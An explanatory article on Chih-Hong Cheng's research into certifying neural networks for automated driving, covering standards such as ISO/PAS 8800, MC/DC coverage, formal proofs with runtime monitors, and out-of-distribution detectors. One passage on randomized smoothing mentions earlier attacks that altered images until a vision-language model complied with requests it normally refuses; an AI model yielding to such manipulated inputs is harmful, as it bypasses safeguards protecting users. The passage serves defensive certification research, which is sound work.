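# Chih-Hong Cheng on certifying neural networks for safety-critical systems

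## What certification assumes and where neural networks break it

Chih-Hong Cheng is a computer scientist who works on safety engineering and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving things about programs) for machine learning, mostly in automated driving. He studies certification, in which a developer convinces an authority or an independent assessor that a system is safe enough to use. Certification is well established for software in aircraft, cars and industrial plants, but it is hard to apply to neural networks. A network is a large function made of simple units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit example data, so no programmer writes down the rule it follows. Since at least 2017, Cheng and a changing group of co-authors have studied how much of established certification practice applies to neural networks.

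Cheng received his doctorate from the Technical University of Munich in 2012. He then worked at the research institutes fortiss, in Munich, and Fraunhofer IKS, and in industrial research at the engineering company ABB and the car-parts maker DENSO. In 2024 he moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, where he still has a part-time post. The University of Oldenburg's profile *Chih-Hong Cheng* gives his current chair as Safety and Explainability of Learning Systems. Automotive IQ's *Chih-Hong Cheng*, a speaker biography from his Fraunhofer years, lists him as an expert and sub-team lead for ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles, then in draft.

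### How conventional certification works

Certifiers focus more on how developers built a program than on what it does. In aviation, for example, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the reasoning behind DO-178B, the predecessor of today's DO-178C. Developers write a finite list of checkable requirements. They then write code and record which requirement each piece serves, which is called traceability. They derive tests from the requirements, never from the code, and only then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If some code was not exercised, a test may be missing, a requirement may not have been written down, or the program may do something nobody asked for.

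A coverage criterion sets how much testing is enough. For the most critical class of airborne software, the criterion is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next, and the conditions are the simple statements inside it. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough: one with both conditions false, which makes the outcome false, and one each with only A or only B true, which makes it true. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ, and *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) presents MC/DC as the practical compromise that avoids this exponential growth. Real avionics code contains decisions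 with 36 conditions or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

Cheng refers to several safety standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) summarises it as requiring manufacturers to identify risks and control them with independent safety mechanisms. DO-178C covers airborne software. All three standards deal with malfunction, where a chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake. But a system can also do harm when every part works as built, because its function performs too poorly or its specification is incomplete. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency. It is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448, often called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended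 functionality".

A network's failure to notice a pedestrian will often belong in that last category. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, point out that the data-driven engineering process alone can cause such a failure, even when the hardware is sound and the code is correct. The network may have extrapolated badly between training examples that it classifies correctly. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They write that a learned component has to meet the ordinary functional-safety standards like any other part, but that the crucial gap lies in the intended functionality.

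For cars, the standards body ISO addressed that gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It also adds a model of how AI errors arise, a reference life cycle for AI safety, a method for deriving safety requirements, guidance on managing data, and measures for cars already on the road. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements on process or product. Each project must therefore build its own safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The document concentrates on machine learning in general and omits the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

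That leaves a good deal of work to the manufacturer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down a vehicle-level limit on risk into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a human stands by to take over. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed people in the industry and found individuals who knew ISO/PAS 8800 but hardly any company with a formal framework for conforming to it. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

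### The 2017 criteria

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues set out what they thought certifiers would have to change, seven years before ISO published its document. The two-page paper, published at the DATE conference in March 2018, puts most of the proposal in a single table. Cheng and colleagues take the underlying principle of certification to be that the specification must be right and the implementation must satisfy it. The table divides this into understandability, correctness and validity, and for each gives the existing practice and an adaptation for neural networks. Plus signs mark additions, and the only minus sign is beside MC/DC.

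Engineers can understand conventional software by tracing a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. They can't do the same with a neural network, whose layers of neurons transform long lists of numbers. Cheng and colleagues want to trace neurons to features instead, by establishing the conditions under which individual neurons become active. One neuron might respond, for example, whenever there is a vehicle in the lane to the left. They acknowledge that in their own case study, techniques such as deconvolution, which projects a neuron's response back onto the input, provided this understanding only in part.

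Later work makes the row look even weaker. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) remark in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* that the activation of a single neuron usually has no strong connection to the whole network's result. They were objecting to certain test metrics, but the point counts equally against certifying a network neuron by neuron, because even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain an output that depends on many neurons together.

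For correctness, Cheng and colleagues would replace MC/DC with formal analysis against safety properties, in which a computer generates a proof that the network obeys, for example, a traffic rule. They call the resulting claims "best effort" because the rules people can write down formally cover only part of what a driving function has to do.

Validity means that the specification describes the right system. For ordinary software, engineers establish this through prototypes, design reviews and acceptance tests. For a network, the training data determine most of the intended behaviour, but only implicitly, unlike a written traffic rule. The table therefore adds the validation of data "as a new type of specification", for example by checking that no recordings of risky driving enter the training set of a network that chooses manoeuvres. By 2023 the idea had become a slogan, "data is the new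 specification", which Bensalem and colleagues pair with a systematic way of collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and of adjusting them when the operational domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) changes. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly has a reference life cycle for datasets that runs through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, much like one for software.

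One can check data for completeness with some rigour. Cheng and colleagues describe road scenes by five attributes (weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface). Six sample photographs from a motorway near Munich cover 8.3% of the 72 possible combinations. With 40 two-valued attributes there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, so Cheng and colleagues require only that every pair of values from different attributes appear in the data. The six photographs cover 32 of 57 such pairs, and the tool can propose which scene to record next, in this case a cloudy night in the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend. The 40 attributes would produce 3,120 pairs, which is a feasible number to cover.

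The data may not amount to a specification, because a specification states what must hold in every case, while a dataset gives finitely many examples and leaves the rest to training. The 2017 paper reports that, of several highway motion predictors trained on the same data, not all could guarantee the safety property. Validated data seem necessary, but the explicit rules in the correctness row are still needed to specify what the data cannot.

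### How many tests MC/DC really needs

The argument for striking out MC/DC has two cases, depending on the network's activation function, the fixed function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If that function is smooth, like the arctangent, the code contains no if-then-else statement, and one test satisfies MC/DC however large the network is. The other common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum through unchanged, so every neuron contains a branch. Cheng and colleagues say MC/DC is then intractable because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

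The paper's claim about arctangent is right, but its claim about ReLU counts combinations of neuron states, which MC/DC does not require. The largest network in its case study has four layers of 60 neurons. Each of the 240 neurons can be on or off, which gives 2²⁴⁰ patterns, or roughly 1.8 × 10⁷², far too many to test. MC/DC treats each decision separately, and the decision inside a ReLU (is the sum positive?) has a single condition. The n + 1 rule therefore gives two tests per neuron, one with it on and one with it off. For 240 neurons that is at most 480 tests, and probably far fewer, since every input sets all 240 neurons at once. A neuron that never switches, whatever the input, would need a separate explanation, as unreachable code does in ordinary software.

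The single-condition case is common in the kind of software MC/DC is meant for. In the code from five airborne systems that Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate, about four-fifths of the logical expressions have just one condition.

Cheng's next paper on the subject partly corrects the slip. Cheng and colleagues repeat that MC/DC "may lead to" an exponential number of branches, and they count 2²⁵⁶ patterns for a layer of 256 neurons. They then define their own metric, which can be applied to neurons singly, in pairs or in triples. For single neurons, the table has two cells per neuron, on and off, so the layer has 512 cells to fill. For pairs, it has 130,560. The single-neuron version includes what the testing literature calls neuron coverage, and for a ReLU layer its requirement is the same as that of MC/DC.

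So MC/DC on a ReLU network takes little effort, but it provides very little evidence about safety. The 2017 paper's conclusion therefore still holds, though for a better reason than the paper gave. Coverage is useful in aviation because it is linked to requirements. When Hayhurst and colleagues call a piece of code exercised, they mean that somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to, so a gap in coverage can expose a function that nobody intended. A neuron doesn't trace to any requirement, so if a test set never activates neuron 117, the tester learns that another input is needed but not which behaviour has gone unchecked. Bensalem and colleagues argue that neurons lack the clear meaning that program variables have and that layers do not correspond to statements, so coverage metrics borrowed from software testing may have no correlation with the properties under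 test.

The number of tests required also depends on the activation function. Replacing ReLU with arctangent in the 240-neuron network reduces it from as many as 480 to one, though the two networks might drive equally well. The number for ordinary code also depends to some extent on how the code is written, since programmers can implement one requirement in several equivalent ways, but each version must still meet that same requirement.

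Structural coverage also correlates only weakly with defects in networks, according to Bensalem and colleagues, so raising it may not reveal more faults. This empirical claim is the weaker part of the case, because they make it in a review of the field and give no measurement of their own. They grant that coverage metrics help testers generate more varied inputs and find some kinds of defect, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. But a certifier needs a rule for when to stop testing, and neuron coverage does not provide one.

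The 2²⁴⁰ patterns are also a problem for the method Cheng would use in place of MC/DC, because a proof about every possible input may, in the worst case, have to account for every pattern the network can reach.

### Six limiting factors and "possible perfection"

By 2023 the list of obstacles to a safe intended functionality had grown, and Bensalem and colleagues name six. Two continue themes from the 2017 table: the central role of data, and the failure of classical verification to scale to large, highly non-linear functions. A third is the environment, because people use learning for open and changing surroundings, such as city traffic, that are hard to analyze systematically. A fourth is uncertainty from the data and from training, which casts doubt on the validity of any single prediction even though the mathematics of training is transparent.

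The remaining two have more to do with engineering practice. The first is that it can be hard to define safety for the learned component. For an object detector, engineers can set a maximum error rate, but for a controller that learns by trial and error, they must translate the safety requirement into reward signals, the scores from which it learns. The second is that teams keep improving the component after release, while also having to design hardware and software that withstand ordinary faults. The authors complain that standards and guidelines offer only high-level principles and leave the concrete methods to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800, published a year later, does not resolve this, since it states that detailed requirements are impossible.

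The six factors reflect a difference in what assessors can hope for. Conventional safety engineering has a notion of "possible perfection", which Bensalem and colleagues take from the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby. A program can be simple enough, and its specification clear enough, that an assessor has grounds to believe it contains no faults and can put a probability on that belief. Bensalem and colleagues think this is unlikely for learned models, because failures are too easy to find, the specification is missing, and the learning process is too complex. They present this as a judgement about real-world applications and don't claim to have proved it, but the ease with which researchers produce adversarial examples strongly supports it.

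Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the usual statistical approaches to quality, which work well for physical devices, do not apply to software, and they gave this as one reason aviation relies on structural coverage. Bensalem and colleagues instead accept a statistical guarantee for learned components. Formal proof has a narrower role, since it can establish only that a network never breaks a particular written rule on the inputs the proof covers.

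## Formal proofs that hold under a monitored assumption

In their 2017 case study, Cheng and colleagues tried formal proof on a motion predictor for motorway driving. The network takes 84 numbers describing the car's speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's next sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The safety property is that when there is a vehicle on the left, the mean leftward velocity must stay below a limit. A network could satisfy this property and still give some probability to a sharp move left.

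Formal verification of this property has to cover every combination of the 84 numbers that puts a vehicle on the left.

### Turning a network into constraints

Once training has fixed the weights, everything a ReLU network does is linear except the step y = max(0, x) that each neuron applies to its weighted sum x. Cheng and colleagues handle that step with a mixed-integer linear encoding, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual version gives each neuron a variable b, which is either 0 or 1, and a constant M that is larger than x can ever be in either direction:

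y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + M(1 − b), y ≤ M·b

These inequalities force y to equal x when b = 1 and zero when b = 0. The engineer adds the input condition as further inequalities and uses a solver to find the largest possible output.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, use a small example to show why the exact encoding is worth the extra effort. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1.1. Three neurons compute n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) and n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a fourth computes n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃). Bounding each neuron separately gives an upper bound of 3.1 for both n₁ and n₂, and therefore 12.4 for n₄. But n₁ reaches 3.1 only when x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is −1, where n₂ is zero. The exact encoding accounts for this dependency, and the solver finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2.

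The solver copes with the 2²⁴⁰ on-off patterns of the largest motion predictor by fixing a few of the b variables and letting the others take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the output. If that limit is already low enough, the solver can discard every pattern in the branch at once. How much it can discard varies a good deal between networks, as the 2017 results show:

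| Layers × neurons | Highest leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left | Time on 12 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 × 60 | no maximum found before time-out | – |
| 4 × 60 | proved never above 3 m/s | 11,060 s |

The times rise steeply but not steadily, since the network with 100 neurons took a twentieth as long as the one with 80. For the largest network, it was feasible to prove a fixed bound but not to find the exact maximum. The bound is loose, though. A car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a motorway lane in little more than a second, so a network that satisfies the bound could still make a very abrupt lane change into an occupied lane.

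Cheng and colleagues do not state the limit they used to decide which networks satisfied the property. With a limit of 1 m/s, the two smallest networks would pass and the next three would fail. All of the networks were trained on the same data, yet only some satisfied the property, so an engineer can't assume that a proof for one network holds for another.

### How far verification has come

Those times are now nine years old. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a July 2026 contest between thirteen verification tools. One benchmark consists of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each fairly close in size to the motion predictor, with 300 neurons but only five inputs. When researchers first posed the benchmark's 186 questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never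 finished. In the contest, the three highest-placed tools each answered all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

The largest network in the contest is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it. Each property states that changing some or all of the pixels in one particular photograph, within set limits, cannot change the label. These properties are much narrower than the one from 2017, which covered every traffic situation with a vehicle on the left. Verifiers can now handle far larger networks partly because each property covers a much smaller set of inputs.

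Even these local questions remain hard for some networks. The contest's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their contributors shrank them to make verification possible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the contributors had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so this benchmark is a poor test for false proofs. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN also ran on small image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and for one of them it could not settle 14% of the questions within 1,000 seconds each.

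A certifier also has to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. By Ladner and colleagues' count, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. As a longer-term goal, they want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

### Why camera images defeat the direct method

The motion predictor's inputs have meanings, so "there is a vehicle on the left" is easy to write as a constraint. Cheng and colleagues use their toolkit to verify a network that chooses which car an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its inputs also have meanings: they are the lane boundaries and up to ten boxes drawn around detected vehicles. If boxes 9 and 10 are empty, the network must not choose either of them, and both the condition and the requirement are easy to state.

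Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as inequalities on the pixel values of a camera image. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that if the pixels are left unrestricted, the solver always produces a counterexample, but experts reject it because the image has no texture or is otherwise unlike a road. The networks are also too large for exact methods, since they take millions of pixels as input and have many layers to encode.

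Their study examined a network that Audi had developed as a backup for its main perception system. This "direct perception" network takes a camera image and outputs values a controller can use directly: the next point to drive towards and the car's orientation there. Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

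Cheng and colleagues first have people label images by whether the road bends right. They then train a small classifier to predict these labels from the values of neurons in a late layer of Audi's network, rather than from the image. The remaining layers of Audi's network take the same values as input, so the safety question becomes whether any values of these neurons make the classifier output "bends right" while the remaining layers output "steer far left".

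This removes the pixels and all the earlier layers from the problem. The step is sound because every image produces some set of values at that late layer, so if no set of values leads to the bad outcome, no image does. But the neurons could take any values, including many that no road scene would produce, and a proof that has to cover them all will usually fail. Static analysis could narrow the range by working forward from the pixels, but its bounds are loose and still allow for images of pure noise.

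Cheng and colleagues instead run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the layer. These ranges form a box abstraction, and the solver needs to consider only values inside the box. While the network is in operation, a runtime monitor raises an alarm if a neuron's value leaves its recorded range. In a later version, the engineer also widens each range by a small adjustable margin. The proof shows that the property holds as long as the neuron values stay inside the box, which the monitor checks. Researchers in formal methods call this kind of conditional proof assume-guarantee verification.

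### Tightening the box

A box bounds each neuron separately, so it can include combinations of values that never occurred in the data. Suppose two neurons have recorded ranges v₁ in [0, 2] and v₂ in [−1, 1], the output is v₁ − 2v₂, and any output above 3.5 is unsafe. The largest output in the box is 4, at v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1, so the proof fails.

Suppose the engineer also recorded the difference between the two neurons, v₁ − v₂, and it never exceeded 2 in the training data. The output equals (v₁ − v₂) − v₂, which is at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the proof succeeds. The monitor must check the difference as well as the two ranges. Otherwise the point v₁ = 2, v₂ = −1 would raise no alarm, although its difference is 3 and its output is 4.

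Cheng and colleagues needed this refinement in practice because the plain box was often too coarse for a meaningful proof. They recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons in the layer. This adds fewer than one check per neuron, and a graphics processor can compute all the differences in parallel.

### What the Audi study proved

The training data came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, with variations in weather and lane. Using this data, Cheng and colleagues proved conditionally that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a bend, a more likely mistake that is still dangerous. They suspected a limitation of the network itself, but the failed proof doesn't establish that, because the values the solver found may lie in a part of the box that no real image reaches.

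The method could not express some conditions at all. They tried to train a classifier for whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, and it did little better than chance. They explain this by saying that a network which reduces an image to a few numbers discards whatever it does not need to compute them, so its late layers may hold no information about neighbouring cars. This is a serious restriction, since the condition in the 2017 property was a vehicle in the next lane, which could be expressed there because it was among the network's inputs.

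If the classifier answers "bends right" for a straight road, the error is harmless because the proof then covers more images than it needs to. But if it misses a right-hand bend, the proof leaves that image out. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows the condition and the classifier misses it. They also require the network to behave safely on any training images the classifier misses.

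γ can look reassuringly small when the condition is rare. If 2% of images show a sharp right-hand bend and the classifier misses a quarter of them, γ is only 0.5%, so the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%. Yet the proof leaves out one sharp bend in four. An assessor would need the miss rate among the bends themselves, and somebody has to estimate that from labelled data, so part of the evidence is statistical even though the solver's part is exact.

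### What an unfamiliar image does to the proof

An image unlike the training data can still produce neuron values inside the box. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give the example of training data that form separate clusters. A single box around the clusters also encloses the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar input can produce values there without triggering an alarm. Several smaller boxes would leave out some of that space.

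The proof about the last layers remains true in such a case, because it covers every point in the box, but the neuron values may not reflect the actual road. Suppose that snow hides the lane markings and the early layers process a right-hand bend as if it were a left-hand one. The neuron values then look like those of an ordinary left-hand bend, so they lie inside the box. The classifier outputs "no right bend", the network steers left, and the monitor raises no alarm.

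The guarantee therefore assumes both that the neuron values are in the recorded region and that the classifier has described the scene correctly, but the monitor checks only the first. The proof rules out one kind of error, in which the early layers extract the right information and the last layers act on it badly. That is useful evidence, but it is much less than a proof that the car never steers left on a right-hand bend.

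If the monitor raises an alarm, engineers may decide that the new images belong to the operational domain and enlarge the region to include them. Cheng and Yan look for ways to avoid repeating the whole proof. Their stored proof contains a region of permitted values for each layer. If the enlarged set of inputs ends up inside the old region after two layers, the rest of the old proof still applies.

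In their small example, the inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the old proof held as long as n₄ did not exceed 12. Extending the inputs to 1.1 raises the rough bound on n₄ to 12.4, which is over the limit, but the exact maximum is only 6.2, so the proof still holds. On a one-tenth-scale model car, the new proof took as little as 0.16% of the original time. Faster proofs make it easier to keep enlarging the region, but a larger region also lets more unfamiliar images through without an alarm.

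### Randomized smoothing for larger models

Exact methods can't handle vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, including Cheng, 2025) uses a statistical method instead. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much either.

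If the majority answer has probability p, above one half, then no alteration of the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody knows p exactly, so the method computes a lower limit for it from n samples. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous answers give p ≥ 0.933 and a radius of about 0.75. With 10,000 unanimous answers the radius is about 1.6, so a hundred times the work roughly doubles it.

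Smoothing needs a fixed list of possible answers, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many different ways. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model to sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. If this model errs at a rate ε below one half, and q is the lower limit computed from its labels, the corrected limit is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For any q above one half, this is at least q, so they conclude that the radius remains valid even if the errors are ignored.

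The derivation assumes that the second model makes both kinds of error equally often, and that conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose instead that the model labels 40% of harmful answers as harmless but never labels a harmless answer as harmful. If half of the answers are harmless, it will label 70% of all answers as harmless, and the method will wrongly certify that most answers are harmless.

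Seferis and colleagues used the open model LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the second model. Their prompts came from earlier work in which attackers altered an image until a model complied with a request it would normally refuse. Averaged over the prompts, the radius with 100 samples was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and about half the radius with 10,000. Earlier work had put the requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 samples. They could not certify some prompts because the model gave mostly harmful answers even to the noisy images.

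On four A100 graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a driving system that processes ten images a second would need a far faster method. The radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.75 does not cover changing a single pixel from black to white.

Randomized smoothing avoids having to specify "the road bends right" by checking only whether the answer stays the same near a given image. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so a developer who deploys the model without the noise and the voting does not get it. The majority may also be wrong. The guarantee covers only changes to the image, and Seferis and colleagues leave altered text prompts to future work because words have no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise.

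## Runtime monitors and the requirements they must meet

A conditional proof needs a runtime monitor to check its assumption, and engineers also monitor networks for which they have no proof. Monitoring ordinary software is fairly simple, because the monitor can read the program's state and compare it with a written rule. In their 2023 tutorial on monitoring perception, Cheng and colleagues explain why this approach fails for an object detector. The detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give an object the wrong class or size. To catch any of these errors directly, the monitor would need a correct description of the road, which nothing in the car can supply.

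Engineers therefore have to infer errors from indirect evidence. They can compare the camera's result with another sensor's, or use domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, which rule out a pedestrian who moves twenty metres in a tenth of a second. They can also check consistency over time, raising an alarm if a car vanishes for one frame and then returns. These checks work equally well for perception software that involves no learning. Neural networks offer a fourth kind of evidence, the values of their neurons, and Cheng's monitors mostly use that.

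An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. With a detector running at 10 frames per second, a car at 108 km/h travels 3 metres between frames. If a consistency check needs five frames to establish that the detector has lost a pedestrian, the car travels 15 metres before it starts to brake. Cheng and colleagues point out that with a long enough delay, even full braking cannot prevent the collision. A check that reacts to a single frame avoids the delay, but it also reacts to every flicker in the detector's output.

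### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The obvious monitor, which raises an alarm when a classifier's highest class probability is low, can miss many inputs that belong to none of the classes. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the classifier assigned some digit a probability above 0.95.

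The cause is partly the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the probabilities of the ten digits always add up to 1, with no probability left for "not a digit". If one digit's score is 6 higher than each of the others, its probability is 98%, whatever the picture shows.

Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax helps somewhat. With a constant of 3, the lead of 6 shrinks to 2 and the probability falls to 45%, while a lead of 12 still gives 86%. In the demonstration, this adjustment and a cut-off of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing without harming performance on digits. But clothing looks nothing like digits, and Cheng and colleagues cite their reliance on this one set of unfamiliar pictures as an example of unprincipled data collection.

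### Where to draw the boundary of normal behaviour

Monitors that read neuron values need a boundary between normal and abnormal. Machine learning researchers often set it by assuming that the values follow a particular distribution. The simplest monitors record each neuron's mean and standard deviation and raise an alarm when a value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values are Gaussian, 99.7% of them fall within that range. For other distributions, the only general guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees only that at least 89% do. Cheng and colleagues recommend the inequality as the more cautious choice, but guaranteeing 99.7% with it requires a range of about 18 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and few values would fall outside that.

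Researchers in formal methods usually enclose every value recorded from the data, as a box abstraction does. This requires no assumption about the distribution, and the monitor never raises an alarm on the data used to build it. But a single odd or mislabelled image enlarges the region of normal behaviour, whereas it would hardly change a mean calculated from thousands of images.

Cheng and two co-authors proposed another enclosing monitor in 2018, based on activation patterns. It records a 1 for each neuron whose value is above a threshold, usually zero, and a 0 otherwise. Suppose the training images produced only two patterns over four neurons, 1010 and 1011, and a new image produces 0110. This differs from 1010 in two positions and from 1011 in three, so its smallest Hamming distance (the number of differing positions) is 2. The monitor raises an alarm if the tolerance is 1 but not if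 it is 2.

The tolerance strongly affects how many patterns the monitor accepts. Of the 16 possible patterns in this example, it accepts 2 at tolerance 0, 8 at tolerance 1 and 14 at tolerance 2. The engineer has to find a suitable tolerance by experiment. A compact data structure, the binary decision diagram, makes the check fast even for many neurons.

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), which he wrote alone, Cheng reports that tiny changes in the light caused false alarms when he took such a monitor from standard image collections to a laboratory race track. He considers a false-alarm rate of, for example, 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. At 10 frames per second, that rate would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

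He solves this by allowing for small disturbances when building the monitor. For each training image, he calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take if every input value changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. If a neuron's value could lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3, the monitor records both 0 and 1 for it. This provably prevents any input within Δ of a training image from raising an alarm. On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, or from about one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds at the same frame rate. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

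The proof covers only false alarms, though. As with a box abstraction, the monitor can still miss an unfamiliar image, which is the worse failure for safety. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

### Four requirements for a detector

The 2023 tutorial ends by noting that nobody has a rigorous method for designing these monitors. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose the beginnings of one. An OoD detector is a monitor that raises an alarm on out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, those unlike the training data. The term has no agreed precise definition, so Cheng and colleagues start from what a safe system needs:

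1. The detector must accept only inputs inside the operational domain. If the system is not meant to work in snow, the detector must reject snowy images.
2. If the system is uncertain and reports this, its output counts as correct.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate must be below a set limit ε.
4. If the network is uncertain, the detector must reject the input.

Requirements 2 and 3 bound the error rate of the whole system by splitting its inputs into two cases. Suppose the system reports uncertainty on 20% of inputs and is wrong on 0.5% of the rest. The uncertain inputs add no errors by definition, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5%, or 0.4%. The overall rate stays below ε whatever the split. The definition makes sense only if the car can do something safe when the system reports uncertainty, which can be hard on a motorway.

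The other two requirements are that every input the detector accepts must lie inside the operational domain and inside the region where the network is certain. Engineers can check these separately. For the second check, they need a measure of certainty that does not come from the network, because a network can be confident even about an irrelevant input, such as a picture of a shirt. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether the network answers correctly and then running it on many slightly altered copies of the input, much as in randomized smoothing.

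Developers often judge confidence by calibration instead. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Cheng and colleagues argue that a good calibration score does not establish safety, and simple examples support this. A network that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a perfect score, but it is far less safe than one that reports the same confidence and is right 99.99% of the time, which has a worse score. They add that work on calibration can easily become unnecessary engineering, since it may be enough to show that the error rate on accepted inputs is below ε.

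The operational domain can also be impossible to recognise from an image. If a car is allowed to drive itself only in Munich, an ordinary OoD detector is unlikely to tell a Munich street from one in another German city, so it cannot meet the first requirement. Cheng and colleagues therefore want developers to define the domain by attributes they can analyse in images, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians.

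A more basic objection to the containment requirements is that a detector can meet them by rejecting everything. The set of accepted inputs is then empty, so it lies inside any region. A system that always reports uncertainty makes no errors, but it is useless. None of the four requirements sets a minimum for how much the detector must accept. Cheng treated frequent false alarms as unacceptable in 2020, and his later work on object detection measures how much accuracy a more cautious network loses. A complete specification would need a fifth requirement that limits how often the detector may reject inputs from inside the operational domain.

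### Learned and conventional checkers

Safety engineers often use a doer-checker pattern, in which one component does the task and another checks the result and can intervene. Cheng and colleagues observe that many of the best out-of-distribution (OoD) detectors are themselves machine-learned. They argue that developers must build these detectors with even more rigour because they act as the checker. But a learned checker is hard to certify for the same reasons as the network it checks.

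In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler components that engineers can build and assure by conventional methods. This approach suits an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can take over. It would also deal with the Munich example, since satellite positioning can establish which city a car is in. Sometimes engineers can also change the task so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track.

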